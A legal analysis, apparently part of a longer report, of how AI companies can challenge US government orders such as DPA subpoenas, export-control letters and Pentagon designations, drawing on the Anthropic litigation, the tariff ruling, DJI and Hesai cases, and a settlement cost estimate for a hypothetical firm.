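### Obey under protest, or refuse

Whether a firm is safer refusing an order or obeying it depends on which side has to go to court first. If a firm objects to a DPA subpoena, the government must ask a judge to enforce it, so the firm can usually wait and argue its case there. An export-control letter takes effect when the firm receives it, and a firm that ignores it risks prosecution. Its executives could argue at trial that the letter was unlawful, but few would want to take that risk. Lawyers therefore normally advise a firm to comply, state in writing that it considers the order unlawful,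 and sue.

Obeying an order is a poor choice when the result is irreversible. If officials told Northgate, the hypothetical AI firm, to hand over its weights by Friday, winning in court the following week would not make the weights secret again. Northgate would need a temporary restraining order before the deadline.

Informal demands are harder to challenge. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a firm can contest only a "final" action, one that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. The government argued that Hegseth's post announcing the boycott was not final, since he plainly had no power to order one. The Northern District of California rejected this argument because it would shield the most obviously unlawful orders from review. A phone call leaves much less to challenge than a public post, so a firm should at least ask officials to put any request in writing.

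### Choosing the court

A company can be right that a government order is illegal and still have its case dismissed for suing in the wrong court. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), two small businesses had won a preliminary injunction against President Trump's emergency tariffs in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the tariffs were illegal but ordered the businesses' case dismissed, because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. The Supreme Court could still end the tariffs because another group, led by V.O.S. Selections, had sued in the trade court.

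An AI firm must challenge a section 4713 exclusion or a CFIUS decision in the D.C. Circuit. It can take most other disputes to a district court, often in Washington or near its headquarters. The government may respond that the dispute is about a contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. In April 2025 the Supreme Court let officials stop paying some education grants partly for that reason. A firm that wants an order suspended should therefore challenge the order's legality rather than ask the court to enforce a contract.

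The choice of claim also affects who benefits from a win. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should go no further than needed to give complete relief to the parties that sued. It left open whether courts can use the APA to cancel an agency's order for everyone. A firm whose customers are also under pressure has good reason to include an APA claim, even if its constitutional claim is stronger.

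### The grounds for a challenge

#### An order that the statute does not allow

Trump based his tariffs on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation". Six justices held that those words did not give him the power to tax imports. When Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it normally uses a word such as "duty" and often caps the rate or duration. IEEPA also lets the president "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading that word to include taxation would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

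An AI firm's lawyers can likewise compare the power an official claims with the words Congress chose elsewhere. This method works less well against export controls because they are exempt from most APA review.

#### Arbitrary action and pretext

The APA also requires an official to consider the relevant facts and give an explanation that fits them. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had decided much earlier and that his staff had looked for a department to make the request. The Supreme Court accepted that Ross had the power to add the question but sent the decision back because his stated reason was contrived, and the administration then dropped the question.

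An official may still start with a preference. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted an immigration decision that the President had wanted from the start, because the department had spent six weeks reconsidering it. By contrast, Michael wrote the memorandum against Anthropic one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

Judges normally look only at the agency's own file. They can consider other evidence if there are signs of bad faith, as Judge Lin did when she admitted Michael's "very close" email into evidence, so a firm should keep every message it receives from officials.

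#### Due process

To claim a right to be heard, a company must show that the government took away something the law protects. Damage to its reputation alone is not enough. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief posted notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to one woman. She had a right to a hearing because the notices disgraced her and changed her legal rights.

Two Chinese companies relied on this rule in August 2026, with opposite results. The Pentagon had publicly listed both as "Chinese military companies", which excludes them from some government contracts. The drone maker DJI argued that the listing had shut it out of its trade. Writing for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Garcia (2026) rejected that claim in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* because DJI was still the market leader. Four days later, writing for a different panel in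 *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) ruled for Hesai, a maker of laser sensors that had based its claim on its exclusion from government contracts. DJI had forfeited that argument by not making it on appeal.

The Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the decision, as CFIUS must under *Ralls*. To postpone those steps, the Pentagon needed a specific reason for urgency, such as a risk that the company would hide assets, and not just a general concern for national security. But the court left Hesai's designation in force while the Pentagon corrected the procedure.

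#### Retaliation and pressure on others

A firm can defeat an order under the First Amendment even if the official would otherwise have the power to give it. Under the test used in Anthropic's San Francisco case, the firm must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

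Challengers usually rely on timing and officials' own words as evidence of motive, so a government that is careful about both is harder to beat. The California court distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit case in which federal unions challenged an executive order and lost. In that case, the hostile remarks were in talking points issued with the order, and the order itself had a legitimate security basis. In the California case, Trump and Hegseth put their insults in the announcements themselves.

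Officials can also punish a firm through its suppliers. After a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, pressed insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association. The NRA sued, alleging that she had offered to be lenient about Lloyd's of London's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct would violate the First Amendment. An appeals court still dismissed the damages claim later, because the law had not been clear enough when Vullo acted.

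The same rule would cover an official who warned a cloud company against renting chips to an outspoken AI firm. Proving a violation would be difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users lost because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had led to the removal of their posts. The cloud company would know what the official had said, but it might not want to testify if it also sold to the Pentagon.

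#### Compelled speech

If officials ordered a firm to retrain its model, the firm would rely largely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to claim that training is expression. That case concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the laws were valid. It also left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour count as expression.

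A firm that writes rules for its model's conduct and trains the model to follow them resembles the platforms in *Moody*. But the comparison weakens because the firm does not choose each answer and cannot fully predict it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in *Moody* whether people make an expressive choice when they let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025, a Florida judge in a suit over a teenager's suicide was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

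The government would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had made universities give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal money, and the Supreme Court held that the law regulated law schools' conduct, not their speech. An order to supply an existing model without contract limits looks similar. An order to make a model defend mass surveillance would be much closer to compelled speech. An order to retrain a model to write code for breaking into computers is somewhere in between, probably nearer to conduct.

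### How far judges defer

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now determine the best reading themselves, though they may still consider an agency's view persuasive.

The ruling left two kinds of deference in place. When Congress expressly gives an official discretion, courts mainly check that the official stayed within the limits Congress set. Courts still defer to officials' findings of fact and predictions about security.

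In a single case, a court can interpret the statute itself and still defer to the government's judgment on other questions. The DPA lets the President allocate services as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate", so a court would rarely question his view that the military needs a model, but it would decide for itself whether "services" include retraining one. Under section 3252, a judge decides what "adversary" means but gives weight to the Pentagon's estimate of the danger.

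Courts can defer heavily to the government on facts. The Pentagon's case against DJI relied partly on a news article about subsidies for 1,636 companies that China had recognized as technology centres. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received any assistance through that recognition. The D.C. Circuit still accepted the inference that DJI had received assistance, because the article supported it and the standard of proof is low.

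The government has sought similar deference for its fears about AI. At the July hearing in Anthropic's case, its lawyers called models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The harder a model is to inspect, the more a case depends on prediction, and judges are most cautious about prediction. But Judge Lin did not accept opacity as a reason to exclude only Anthropic.

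#### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine, by contrast, favors the challenger when an official claims a vast power. In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's half-century. The government itself projected that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion.

The justices disagreed about whether they needed the doctrine:

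| Justices | View of the doctrine in the tariff case |
|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | It applied, and the President lacked clear authority |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | The Court did not need it, because ordinary reading gave the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | They dissented, and Kavanaugh's opinion proposed an exception for foreign affairs |

The government argued that the doctrine should not cover emergency laws. Roberts answered that emergencies can be a pretext for taking power from Congress, and that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis. He also rejected a foreign-affairs exception for tariffs, a power that belongs to Congress alone in peacetime, but left open what might apply to other powers. Endrias and Rozenshtein therefore go a little too far when they read his opinion as also rejecting an exception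 for national security. The government could argue that equipping the armed forces is closer to the President's own constitutional role than imposing tariffs is.

Lower courts had also disagreed about whether the doctrine binds the President or only agencies, particularly in reviewing President Biden's vaccine rule for federal contractors. Roberts applied it to Trump, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a separate opinion that "the President must identify clear statutory authority" (quoted in Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law*). But only three justices relied on the doctrine to reject the tariffs, so lower courts have no majority opinion to follow on either dispute.

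Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the decision may reshape presidential power well beyond trade. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) instead describes the doctrine as more tenuous than before. The doctrine would be most useful to AI firms if a president tried to license the whole industry under an old statute. An order against one company is less likely to have the economic significance the doctrine requires, even if the order is just as new.

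#### *Trump v. Hawaii*

The government's preferred precedent on motive is *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). Trump had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the country, and as President he restricted entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The Supreme Court upheld the third version of these restrictions five to four. The immigration statute gave him very broad discretion, and officials had reviewed other countries' vetting before he issued that version. The Court asked only whether a security purpose could plausibly explain the policy.

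A year later, the same Court refused to believe Ross about the census. Unlike in *Hawaii*, it was reviewing an agency under the APA, which does not apply to the President, and the dispute did not involve foreigners seeking entry. An American AI firm has full constitutional rights, so *Hawaii* should not protect an order like Hegseth's. *Hawaii* would help the government more in defending an export letter that formally restricts only foreigners, especially if officials had written a neutral explanation.

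### Emergency relief and realistic timetables

A firm can ask for a temporary restraining order on the day it sues. It should submit evidence of specific lost contracts, because lost revenue alone rarely persuades a judge.

A court may leave an order in force even when the firm has good evidence. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, although it accepted that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would "likely suffer some irreparable harm", SupplyChainBrain reported.

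| Challenge | First ruling, counted from filing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, over Trump's order against the law firm | 1 day: restraining order granted | Final win after 52 days. The government appealed |
| Anthropic, in San Francisco | 17 days: injunction granted | Final judgment after 171 days |
| Anthropic, in the D.C. Circuit | 30 days: stay refused | Loss after 200 days |
| Xiaomi, over an earlier Pentagon list | 42 days: injunction granted | Removal from the list about two months later |
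| V.O.S. Selections, over the tariffs | 44 days: judgment against the tariffs | An appeals court kept them in force. Final win after ten months |
| Hesai, over its listing | About 14 months: loss | Win on appeal after 27 months, but still listed |

### When the evidence is secret

The government can ask a judge to read classified evidence without showing it to the company. Since 2024, a statute has expressly allowed this in cases about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The company can ask for an unclassified summary, or for a lawyer with a security clearance to see the evidence. In a 2012 case about an Oregon charity, the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have offered something like this, but that the charity would have lost anyway.

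Secrecy can also cause problems for the government. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The trial judge, who did not read the secret version, relied on other parts of the file to uphold the finding. Garcia reversed that part of the ruling because a court may uphold a decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The trial court can now read the secret version and decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it.

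If the Secretary limits disclosure under section 3252, the statute appears to bar all court review. Endrias and Rozenshtein identified several arguments against applying this bar. For example, the bar does not mention constitutional claims, and it arguably does not protect actions that exceed the statute. The Secretary would also struggle to call his reasons secret after posting them online. Anthropic never had to test these arguments.

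### How often companies win

No official count exists of how often companies win national-security cases, and some of the powers are too new to have much of a record. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of the two supply-chain statutes before Anthropic's designation: a September 2025 order against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis.

The Pentagon's lists of Chinese companies provide a better sample of these challenges. The phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction in March 2021 against a listing based partly on a state award to its founder. Luokung, a mapping company, won one two months later. The drug-services company WuXi AppTec won another in August 2026, 60 days after the Pentagon published its latest list. The judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department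 of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared a listing to a scarlet letter.

Including Hesai and DJI, five companies have won at least something, though Hesai and DJI remain listed. These wins don't show that most challenges succeed, because companies with weak cases tend to stay out of court. Faegre Drinker (2026) counted nearly 200 entities on the June list, and few have sued. Courts also ruled for the government when Huawei and Kaspersky challenged acts of Congress, and when Changji Esquel challenged an export blacklisting that was exempt from most APA review.

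In the cases where companies got injunctions, the Pentagon had compiled a thin or careless record, and the law let judges examine it. Drawing on DJI's loss in the trial court, White & Case advises companies to prepare the factual record early because courts defer strongly to security findings. An AI firm that expects a dispute with the government could start by documenting how its models work and who can change them.

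### Why firms settle

A company can win in court and face the same order again. While Hesai's first suit was pending, the Pentagon withdrew its listing and immediately relisted the company for new reasons. It listed Hesai again in June 2026, two months before the appeals court ruled on the previous listing. The Pentagon has listed DJI four times since 2022.

A firm may also win only after most of the damage is done. The government collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs before the Supreme Court ended them, according to The Regulatory Review. Importers can seek refunds, but an AI firm has no equivalent remedy for customers who have moved to a rival model.

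Suppose an order takes Northgate's model off the market. The model earns $4 billion a year after running costs, or about $11 million a day. Northgate's lawyers estimate a 60% chance of winning an injunction after 17 days, and expect the model to stay offline for 200 days if they fail. On average, suing would cost about $990 million in lost earnings. A settlement that restored the model in a week would cost $77 million, so Northgate would be better off settling if the conditions cost it less than about $910 million. The case for settling would be stronger if some customers never returned, and weaker if settling risked further demands.

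The law firms that Trump targeted in 2025 made similar calculations. Paul Weiss got the order against it withdrawn within a week by promising $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Eight other firms also made deals, bringing the total promised to about $940 million of free work. The four firms that sued all won in the trial court, but the firms that settled had worried that clients would leave long before a final ruling.

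AI firms depend on officials for many decisions besides the order they might challenge. The department that imposed the June controls also decides chip-export licences and helps test new models. A share sale like the one Anthropic was preparing in June adds to the pressure not to sue, because a company must tell investors about serious disputes with the government.

Settling also leaves open whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, so the next firm to receive a letter like Anthropic's will have no ruling to cite on that question.
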